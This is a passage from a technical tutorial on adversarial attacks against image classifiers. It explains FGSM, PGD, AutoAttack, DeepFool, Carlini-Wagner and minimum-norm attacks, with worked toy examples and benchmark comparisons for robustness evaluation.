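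So even a perturbation of two brightness steps can influence people. But a tester can reuse a label as long as people still give the same answer. People made relatively few errors even at 16 steps when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered images. Those photographs were 256 by 256 pixels, so the result may not carry over to CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 by 32.

### Whether attackers need small changes

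Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that the usual test has little to do with security. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep an altered image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with the cropping to see the fight. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. An attacker may not need to alter anything, since an imperfect classifier already gets some ordinary images wrong.

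An experiment on MNIST shows how little a norm limit may cover. It used a network that had withstood many attacks at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Changing only background pixels, but by any amount, reduced the network's accuracy to zero while leaving the digits readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused misclassifications, usually within about six attempts.

The usual reply is that a norm limit sets a minimum requirement. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, describes norm limits as a toy game for basic research, useful because the rules are clear and the game is hard to win. Both sides therefore accept that passing such a test does not make a system secure. The reply is convincing if the tester is looking for errors, since a network that changes its answer when nothing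 relevant has changed is wrong, whether or not anyone would attack it that way. But it holds only when the limit is small enough to preserve the correct label. At a limit of 0.4 on MNIST, some images can be altered so much that the correct label changes, and the network should then change its answer.

Meeting the minimum can also lower a network's accuracy on clean images, as many defences do. In one ImageNet comparison that Goodfellow discusses, a defended network made fewer errors than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of the inputs were attacks. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a defence that adds errors on clean images should be presumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow disagrees in the same paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find one and whether it works repeatedly and on other networks.

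### What a test report must state

A robust accuracy figure means little without the conditions of the test. Even the budget is ambiguous without the pixel scale, since a change of 0.03 is about eight brightness steps if values run from 0 to 1, but only about four if they run from −1 to 1. For another tester to compare results, a report should state:

- the norm, the budget and the pixel scale;
- the dataset, the image resolution, and how the tester chose the test images;
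- accuracy on clean images as well as under attack (one network in the RobustBench ranking scored 92.23% and 66.56%);
- what the attacker knew, whether the attack was targeted, and which attack and settings the tester used;
- whether the network had extra training data, which RobustBench flags because it gives a clear advantage;
- how the tester established that labels had not changed, and if people checked them, how many people, how long they looked and how many labels they changed.

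Outside the standard benchmarks, there may be no customary perturbation budget. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that rates how confidently a person would see a faint object in a CT scan. The object is only a slight difference in brightness, so a budget that is safe for photographs could hide or create one. The paper reports attack success at several perturbation sizes and explicitly requires that a human reader's assessment stay the same. Its attacks used the network's own predictions as the starting labels, so the success rates count changed predictions rather than errors. Some of those changes may have corrected a wrong prediction on the clean scan.

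## Searching for an error within a fixed limit on the change

Once a tester has fixed the norm and the budget, they search for an image within the budget whose margin is negative. Trying every candidate is impossible. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so the number of candidates has almost 3,800 digits. A white-box attack uses the gradient to choose a few candidates to try.

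### One step along the gradient

The cheapest method is the signed perturbation that Goodfellow and colleagues used to test the linear account, which they called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the whole budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The loss is a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. The simplest loss is the negative of the margin. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0.

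In the four-pixel network, the margin's gradient at the clean image is (2, 1, −1, −2), so the attack lowers x1 and x2 and raises x3 and x4. A step of 0.03 turns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44) into (0.47, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47). Then h1 = 0.94 + 0.47 = 1.41 and h2 = 0.53 + 0.94 = 1.47, while h3 and h4 stay at zero. The margin is −0.06 and the label is B, so the attack found an adversarial example using a single gradient.

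If the network is linear within the budget, this is the best possible step under an L-infinity limit. Under an L2 limit, the best step is proportional to the gradient itself. With an L2 budget of 0.06, the length of the step above, the best step would lower x1 by 0.038 but x2 by only 0.019, and would reduce the margin by 0.19 instead of 0.18.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression but only an approximation for deep networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it is designed to be fast rather than to find the best perturbation.

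### Why one step can fail where several succeed

The approximation is inaccurate when the gradient changes within the budget. The second example is the image (0.40, 0.45, 0.71, 0.20), which we assume a person labels A. It gives h1 = 1.25, h2 = 1.11 and h3 = 0. Because x3 exceeds x4 by 0.51, h4 is just active at 0.01, and the margin is 1.25 − 1.11 + 0.04 = 0.18. The gradient is (2, 1, 3, −6), so the approximation predicts that a step of 0.03 will lower the margin by 0.36.

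FGSM moves to (0.37, 0.42, 0.68, 0.23), and the margin falls by only 0.16, to 0.02. The label is still A. The reason is that h4 switched off early in the step, and from then on lowering x3 raised the margin. Three steps of 0.01, with a new gradient each time, do better:

| Steps taken | Image | h4 active | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.45, 0.71, 0.20) | yes | 0.18 |
| 1 | (0.39, 0.44, 0.70, 0.21) | no | 0.10 |
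| 2 | (0.38, 0.43, 0.71, 0.22) | no | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.37, 0.42, 0.72, 0.23) | no | −0.02 |

After the first step, the gradient for x3 has changed sign, so the second step moves that pixel in the opposite direction. The label changes to B, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.03. In a real network, thousands of neurons can switch on or off as the image changes. The gradient of the loss changes too, so an attacker who computes it only once can overshoot the point where the loss is highest.

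Carlini and Wagner credit this iterative version of FGSM to Kurakin and colleagues, and note that it produced better results than the single step.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of robustness. For an L-infinity budget it works as follows, where x is the clean image, α the step size and N the number of steps:

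```
for each restart:
    z = x + random noise between −ε and ε in every pixel
    clip z to the range 0 to 1
    repeat N times:
        g = gradient of the loss at z
        z = z + α · sign(g)
        clip each pixel of z to within ε of the same pixel in x
        clip z to the range 0 to 1
        if the network mislabels z: return z
return "no error found"
```

Without the random noise and the restarts, this is the iterative version of FGSM.

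Clipping to within ε is the projection step, which replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside. In the example above, a fourth step would take x1 to 0.36 and x4 to 0.24, each 0.04 from its clean value. Projection returns them to 0.37 and 0.23, while x3 moves to 0.73 without being clipped. The margin is then −0.03, the lowest value possible within this budget. A fifth step takes x3 to 0.74, which switches h4 back on and raises the margin to zero, and a sixth step undoes the fifth. With a fixed step size, the search therefore ends up moving back and forth around the best point. A smaller step size would keep it closer to that point, but the search would take longer to get there.

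A step can also be too small for the number of steps. The allowed range for a pixel is 2ε wide, and a random start may lie near the wrong end of it, so α × N should be at least 2ε. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01. Forty steps can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is less than the full range of 0.6, while a hundred can cross the whole range. Their robust network's accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100.

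Random starts help because the loss has many local maxima, and the nearest one may be too low to change the label. With restarts, a tester counts an image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Twenty restarts reduced accuracy under the 40-step search from 93.2% to 90.4%.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher peaks might exist.

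### One step and many on the same network

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran both attacks on an ordinary MNIST network with 98.63% clean accuracy in a small teaching study, *Evasion Attacks*. The table compares their results with those for the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks.

| Network | Budget | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.02 | 97.67% | 97.58% (20 steps) |
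| MNIST, ordinary | 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% (20 steps) |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% (20 steps) |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% (20 steps) |
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.30 | 1.72% | 0.41% (20 steps) |
| MNIST, robust | 0.3 | 95.6% | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 8/255 | 56.1% | 45.8% (20 steps) |

At a budget of 0.02, the ordinary network is almost linear within the allowed range, and one step of FGSM lowers its accuracy as much as twenty steps of PGD. The gap between the two attacks is widest at 0.15, where FGSM lowers accuracy by 38 percentage points and PGD lowers it by 66. The PGD figure may understate the possible loss, since 20 steps of 0.01 cover only two thirds of the allowed range.

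Going from several steps to many can matter as much as going from one to several. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 steps and then with 200. Of the images ViT-B/16 had classified correctly before the attack, it still classified 60.1% correctly after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. For another network, the drop between 10 and 200 steps was only 2 percentage points. The longer attack took 41 hours of GPU time for the whole set and the shorter one took about 2, so testers have a strong incentive to stop early.

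The 10-step success rate did not predict the further loss (rank correlation −0.006). A better predictor was PGD's gain over the single step, divided by the drop predicted from the gradient. In the second four-pixel example, this ratio is (0.21 − 0.16)/0.36 = 0.14. Each network's median ratio had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the further loss. If a tester had time to run the long attack on only 11 networks, choosing them by this ratio would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points, while choosing them by the 10-step success rate would find 5. The tester can compute the ratio from gradients and margins already needed for the short attack.

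### Which loss to raise

PGD often uses cross-entropy, the same loss used to train the network. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Cross-entropy is then −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class.

This loss can stall an attack on a very confident network. With two classes, its gradient is the margin's gradient multiplied by −(1 − p). At the first clean image in the four-pixel network, p is 0.53, so the multiplier is −0.47 and the attack takes the same step as before. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes no image's label, so the same adversarial examples exist. But it raises the margin at the clean image to 120 and reduces 1 − p to about 10⁻⁵², which is below the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store. The computer therefore records a gradient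 of zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves if it starts at that image.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes this failure in a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective. A strong attack using the cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while the same attack with a different loss reduced it to 41.16%.

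One remedy is to use the negative margin as the loss, which many papers call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. It is positive exactly when the label is wrong, and its gradient does not shrink as the network becomes more confident. It does depend on the scale of the logits, however, so an extreme rescaling could still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by another difference between logits, to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

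DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, this is −3/6 = −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if we multiply all three logits by 1,000. The formula needs at least three classes, so we cannot use it on the four-pixel network.

On 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the best version of PGD with a fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Croce and Hein's automatic choice of step size lowered these averages by one to two points, so changing the loss mattered more than tuning the step size. DLR is a safer choice than the margin loss because, on individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

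In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) propose taking the margin between probabilities instead of logits. They report that this beats other single attacks on the top-ranked networks on RobustBench. But the gradient of this margin also vanishes when the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 1, so it does not fix the failure described above.

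### AutoAttack

By 2020, many published defences had failed under later attacks, often because the original tests used a poor step size or loss. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose either. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds within the limit on the change. For each attack, the last column shows the largest gap between it and the best of the four on any of 49 networks.

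| Component | What it does | Effort per image | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with automatic step size, on cross-entropy | 100 steps | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same method, aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, on a version of DLR | 100 steps per class | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of those nine classes | 100 steps per class | 59 points |
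| Square Attack | Black-box random search, without gradients | 5,000 queries | 70 points |

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed range. It uses momentum, so each move keeps part of the previous one. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving it returns to the best point found so far, so the search gradually shifts from exploring the range to refining that point.

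The four attacks fail on different networks and on different images. On one CIFAR-10 defence with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no errors, but Square Attack brought accuracy down to 20.44%. The four together brought it down to 18.50%, because at least one other attack succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for 8. For the other network, AutoAttack found accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original paper, which had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The results partly support the conjecture about PGD. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered accuracy only from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. But on another defence, accuracy was 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under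 APGD with the DLR loss. PGD can therefore be close to the best available attack on one network and nearly useless on another, even with a well-chosen step size.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It standardised the effort and the settings, so two laboratories testing the same network get comparable figures.

### Settings and signs of trouble

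Researchers still run PGD alongside AutoAttack, but their settings vary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) limits the change to ε = 8/255 and runs PGD for 20 and 100 steps of size ε/10. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, uses 100 steps of size 2/255 and checks for unreliable gradients before it attacks.

| Choice | Common setting | Sign that it is wrong |
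|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 20 to 100 | Accuracy keeps falling when you double the number |
| Step size | ε/10 to ε/4, or 2ε with automatic halving | Steps × size is less than 2ε, or the loss keeps bouncing up and down |
| Starting points | One random start, or up to 20 | Each new restart breaks more images |
| Loss | Cross-entropy and a margin-type loss | Many gradient entries are exactly zero, or switching loss lowers accuracy by several points |
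| Target classes | The nine highest-scoring wrong classes | Targeted runs break many images that untargeted runs missed |
| Projection | Clip to the budget, then to 0–1 | Some pixel has moved by more than ε or lies outside 0–1 |
| Network with random parts | Average 20 gradients at each step | The same image gets different labels on repeated runs |

Impossibly high accuracy also suggests that an attack missed errors. Mądry and colleagues cite a paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing.

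Shortening the protocol makes a network look more robust. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests a quarter of the images, and it acknowledges that the shorter protocol misses errors on some borderline images. This is reasonable for comparing networks within one paper, but the figures are not comparable with those from the full protocol.

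*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) used FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly all ordinary networks below 10% accuracy, which left little difference to compare. Its conclusions stayed the same under AutoAttack for nearly all the configurations it checked. Still, a strong attack with a smaller limit on the change would be better. Under a weak attack, a network can rank highly because its errors are hard to find, as ViT-B/16's were at 10 steps.

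### Proposals to replace or extend AutoAttack

Xie and colleagues complain that running AutoAttack often takes longer than training the network. Their attack uses a single loss. For the first 25 steps it either raises the score of the strongest wrong class or lowers the score of the correct one, then optimizes the difference between the two scores.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) changes which wrong classes an attack targets. AutoAttack targets the nine with the highest scores, but the easiest class to reach may have a lower score that rises faster. If a class is 3 points behind the correct one and gains 10 points on it per unit of perturbation, the attack needs 0.3 units to reach it. For a class that is 5 points behind but gains 25 per unit, the attack needs only 0.2. MALT estimates which classes are easiest to reach by assuming that the network is almost linear over such distances.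 It beat AutoAttack on several robust networks and ran more than five times faster.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object to AutoAttack's fixed design because it measures accuracy at only one limit on the change, does not estimate how far it is from the best possible attack, and cannot trade computation against strength. They replace it with combinations of minimum-norm attacks, chosen to fit within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. To score an attack, they plot accuracy against the size of the allowed change and compare the curve with the one from all the attacks in their pool together. A score of 100% means that the two curves coincide.

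On 13 networks not used to choose the combinations, the largest version matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 in the L2 norm and on 10 in the L-infinity norm. The largest improvement in L2 was nearly 5 points, from 93.67% to 98.42% on one ImageNet network, while improvements in L-infinity were always less than 1 point. The comparison may slightly understate AutoAttack's performance, because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve by drawing straight lines between ten measured budgets. The case for switching is therefore strongest for a tester who works in the L2 norm or needs the whole curve, and weak for one who needs a single L-infinity figure at a usual budget.

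## Finding the smallest change that alters the label

A minimum-norm attack has no fixed budget and instead measures how far each image is from an error. For the first clean image of the four-pixel network, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44), this distance is easy to calculate by hand from the margin, 0.12, and the margin's gradient, (2, 1, −1, −2).

| Norm | Smallest perturbation that brings the margin to zero | Size |
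|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (−0.02, −0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.12/6 = 0.02 |
| L2 | (−0.024, −0.012, 0.012, 0.024) | 0.12/3.162 ≈ 0.038 |
| L0 | (−0.06, 0, 0, 0) | 1 pixel |

In the first two rows, we divide the margin by the sum of the gradient's absolute values, 6, for the L-infinity norm and by the gradient's length, √10 ≈ 3.162, for the L2 norm. In the last row, only x1 changes, and the margin falls by 2 for each unit that x1 falls. Going slightly further in any of these directions changes the label to B.

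These answers are exact because no smaller change could alter the label by switching a neuron on. Only h3 could lower the margin further by switching on, and it stays off until x1 exceeds x2 by 0.5, which would take a change of at least 0.25 in one of the two pixels.

### Why the problem is hard

In the four-pixel network, h1 and h2 are on for every valid image, while h3 and h4 can each be on or off, so the network has four linear pieces. Finding the nearest point in one piece where the margin is zero is a routine calculation, so we could do it for all four and keep the nearest point overall. A network with 100 neurons that can switch can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ pieces, or about 10³⁰. Many of those on-off combinations may never occur, but there is no known quick way to tell which piece contains the nearest error.

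Huang and colleagues note that checking even simple properties of a network's inputs and outputs can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Attacks avoid this difficulty by following gradients to a nearby misclassified image, which may not be the nearest one.

### Putting a price on distance

Szegedy and colleagues made the problem manageable by replacing the requirement that the label must change with a penalty. They chose a target class and minimised

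c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, target class)

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in the target class, and c sets the price of distance. If c is low, the search makes a large change and reaches the target. If c is high, it stays close to the clean image and fails. The attack has four steps:

1. Pick a value of c.
2. Minimise the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine that uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and so chooses better steps than the gradient alone would give.
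3. Check whether the network now gives the target label.
4. Adjust c and repeat, keeping the closest image that succeeded.

This would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in). A deep network's loss is not convex, so the result is only an approximation.

On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured how much distortion the attack needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. For two networks with two hidden layers each, the average root-mean-square change was 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel. Multiplying by the square root of the number of pixels, √784 = 28, gives L2 norms of about 1.6 and 1.8. They also tested linear classifiers trained with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Increasing the penalty raised the average distortion from 0.062 to 0.14, as the linear account predicts for smaller weights,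 but it also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%.

### DeepFool: jumping to the nearest straight boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, offered a faster method that needs no price. It treats the network as if it were linear, jumps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the update for a network with several classes:

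1. For each wrong class, subtract its score from the correct class's score to get the gap, and compute the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide each gap by the length of its gradient, which estimates the L2 distance to that class.
3. Choose the class with the smallest estimate, and move the image against the gradient of its gap by exactly that distance.

With only two classes, the gap is the margin. On the first clean image, DeepFool reaches the boundary in one jump because the network is linear between the image and the boundary. The second clean image, (0.40, 0.45, 0.71, 0.20), is harder because h4 is barely active. Its margin is 0.18 and its gradient is (2, 1, 3, −6), with a squared length of 50, so the first jump subtracts 0.18/50 = 0.0036 times the gradient.

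| Jumps | Image | h4 active | Margin | L2 distance from the clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.400, 0.450, 0.710, 0.200) | yes | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.393, 0.446, 0.699, 0.222) | no | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| 2 | (0.375, 0.437, 0.708, 0.240) | no | 0 | 0.049 |

After two jumps, the image is on the boundary, and a slight extra push changes its label. The perturbation (−0.028, −0.014, 0.014, 0.028) also brings the margin to zero, but it is shorter, with an L2 norm of 0.044. DeepFool's first jump lowered x3 because h4 was still active. Once h4 had switched off, x3 should have been raised instead, and the second jump only partly reversed the decrease. DeepFool doesn't then search for a shorter perturbation, so its distance is about 10% too long.

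### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the idea of a penalty in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but spent far more computation on it and tested each part of the design separately. For the L2 norm, they minimise

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class, or zero if that difference is negative. Here c multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so a larger c makes reaching the target more important. Once the image has reached the target class, f is zero and only the distance matters. Attackers who want a confident error can have f stop at −κ instead of zero, which makes the attack continue until the target class leads by κ.

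In the four-pixel network, with B as the target, f equals the margin as long as the margin is positive. Starting from the first clean image with c = 0.012, the minimum is at the perturbation (−0.012, −0.006, 0.006, 0.012), which is half the required change and leaves a margin of 0.06. At c = 0.024 the minimum is exactly the L2 answer in the first table, and increasing c further does not move it. In a real network, a large c is harmful because the first steps reduce f without regard to distance, and the search can settle on a misclassified image far from the original.

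The attack therefore looks for the smallest c that works. It uses 20 rounds of binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. In a test on MNIST, the distance with the smallest successful c was within 5% of the distance with the best c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner replace each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh(w) lies between −1 and 1, any value of w gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5 and w = 1 gives 0.88. Their own tests suggest that this change of variables hardly matters. For randomly chosen target classes on MNIST, it gave an average L2 distance of 3.47, while clipping pixels to the valid range after each step gave 3.41.

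The choice of f mattered more. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, gave an average distance of 4.35 in the same test. Three functions based on probabilities found adversarial examples for only 44% to 55% of images. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to how the gradient changes along the path. For cross-entropy, they report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant large enough to get the search moving is far too large once the search approaches the boundary. Differences between logits change much more steadily, so one constant can work for the whole path.

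The search treats pixel values as continuous, but image files store whole-number brightness levels, so rounding can undo an attack that has only just crossed the boundary. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel at a time until the label changed again, and this never failed.

The table compares their three attacks, one for each norm, with the best earlier method. The figures are average distances to whichever wrong class was easiest to reach.

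| Norm | Data | Carlini and Wagner | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 8.5 | 17 (saliency map) |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 20 (saliency map) |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 (DeepFool) |
| L2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 (DeepFool) |
| L-infinity | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.14 (iterative FGSM) |
| L-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 (iterative FGSM) |
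| L-infinity | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.004 (one-step and iterative FGSM) |

The improvement is large in the L0 and L2 norms but almost zero in the L-infinity norm. On CIFAR-10, the older L-infinity attack found misclassified images closer to the originals, which contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks are never worse. The L-infinity norm works badly in this kind of search because it depends only on the largest change, so minimising it does not push the optimiser to reduce the others. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fell below it.

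A penalty also works with measures of distance other than norms. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, test networks that classify particle-physics data, where each measurement has a known uncertainty. Their attack divides each change by that measurement's uncertainty and squares the result, so changes that could easily be measurement error add little to the penalty. In a trial on MNIST with invented uncertainties, the network's confidence fell faster on images it had misclassified than on those it had classified correctly. About 80% of the misclassified images received the correct label after the attack.

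### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 norm counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much each one changes, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. Attacks that use this norm have to choose which pixels to change as well as how to change them.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot and colleagues describe an attack that starts with no changed pixels and adds more at each step. It computes how each output changes with each pixel and combines these rates into a saliency map, which scores how useful changing each pixel would be. In the version that Carlini and Wagner describe, the attack scores pixels in pairs. A pair is eligible only if raising both pixels would increase the target class's output and reduce the combined output of all the other classes. Its score is the increase multiplied by the reduction, so a pair that raises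 the target by 3 and lowers the others by 2 scores 6. A pair that raises the target by 5 but also raises the others by 1 is ineligible. The attack changes the best pair, recomputes the map and repeats until the label changes or it has altered too many pixels.

The saliency-map attack searches over pairs of pixels. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs, which is manageable. Carlini and Wagner used ImageNet images with 268,203 values each, or about 36 billion pairs, and counted the attack as a failure on them.

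Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel free to change and runs the L2 attack. It then estimates how much each pixel contributed by multiplying the pixel's change by the gradient at the adversarial image. It restores the pixel that contributed least to its original value, keeps it fixed, and runs the L2 attack again. This repeats until the L2 attack fails, and the L0 attack returns the last successful image. No single remaining pixel seems dispensable at that point, but an entirely different and smaller set might still work.

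### Letting the radius follow the boundary

Twenty rounds of 10,000 steps are 200,000 steps per image, which is too slow for a large test set. Two later attacks search for the distance and the direction in the same run. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an L2 attack, takes a gradient step and then rescales the whole perturbation to a chosen length. It makes the next length slightly shorter if the image is adversarial and slightly longer if it isn't.

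Suppose the attack starts on the first clean image with a perturbation of length 0.05 and changes the length by 5% at each step. Suppose also that the perturbation already points in the best direction, so it changes the label whenever its length exceeds 0.0379. The attack succeeds at 0.05 and at five shorter lengths down to 0.0387, then fails at 0.0368. It increases the length to 0.0386 and succeeds again. After these eight steps, its best distance is within 2% of the minimum, and smaller adjustments would bring it closer. In a real network, the attack also improves the direction during these steps.

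The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) applies this idea to all the usual norms. It keeps the perturbation within a set radius and records the smallest perturbation that has succeeded. Scionis and colleagues used FMN's rule to turn Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, into a minimum-norm attack. Their version estimates the first radius by dividing the margin by the size of the gradient, as in the first table. It then shrinks the radius towards the smallest successful distance so far after each success and expands it after each failure, making smaller adjustments as the run continues.

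### Which attacks come closest

Papers that introduce an attack usually include a comparison that favours it, and the networks and amount of computation vary between papers. *AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps. It used five networks for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, including one undefended network for each dataset. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown adds up to 650.

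The true minimum distances are unknown, so for each image the benchmark uses the shortest distance that any attack found. It then gives each attack the optimality score that Scionis and colleagues later used for combinations of attacks. Suppose the shortest known distances for four correctly labelled images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, and one attack finds 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. Distances are capped at 0.09, where the best known attacks have fooled the network on every image, so the attack's 0.12 counts as 0.09. The shortest known distances average 0.0425 and the attack's distances average 0.0475, so its score is (0.09 − 0.0475)/(0.09 − 0.0425), or 89%. An attack's final score is its average over networks.

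| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet | FMN on the two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% | 85.3% and 87.5% |
| L2 | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | 90.8% and 97.1% |
| L-infinity | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% | Outside the top five, and 98.2% |

In L2 on CIFAR-10, DDN took 278 seconds to match the score that Auto-PGD reached in 709. Auto-PGD is a fixed-budget attack, so the benchmark had to run it at a series of budgets to find the smallest one that worked. It still scored high, so a tester can get good minimum distances from a strong fixed-budget attack by spending more time. DeepFool, in one of the libraries tested, scored only 40.6% in the same setting, but it took 21 seconds, so it may still be useful for a rough first estimate.

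The Carlini-Wagner attack performed poorly in L-infinity on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5% and taking 2,314 seconds. It was designed for 200,000 steps, and the benchmark put it at a disadvantage by allowing only 2,000 passes for both the search over c and the gradient steps, though a tester with limited time faces the same restriction.

The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. In ImageNet tests of Auto-PGD in the L-infinity norm, one library's version scored 97% and the original code scored 39.1%. The two versions used different losses by default. The benchmark also uncovered five programming errors in attack libraries, including one that made DeepFool crash on certain labels. A report that names only the attack therefore leaves out information another tester would need.

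No attack scored 100%, which suggests using several together. Scionis and colleagues built each combination from scratch by repeatedly adding the block of computation that gave the largest rise in average optimality per pass, measured on 17 networks. Their largest L2 combination uses about half of its 12,000 passes on an attack called PDGD and none on DDN, although DDN was available and had led the L2 rankings in AttackBench. This is probably because a combination benefits most from attacks that succeed on different images, and DDN's successes may overlap with those of the other attacks.

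The advantage over AutoAttack is smaller at a single budget than over the whole curve. At the usual L2 budgets, the largest combination reduced accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 networks held back for testing, and left it 1.5 percentage points lower on average. In L-infinity it did so on only 5 of the 13, and AutoAttack left accuracy 0.2 points lower on average. Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the networks at ten budgets. In the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, so a ranking at one budget is a poor guide to the order at another.

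### What a distance proves

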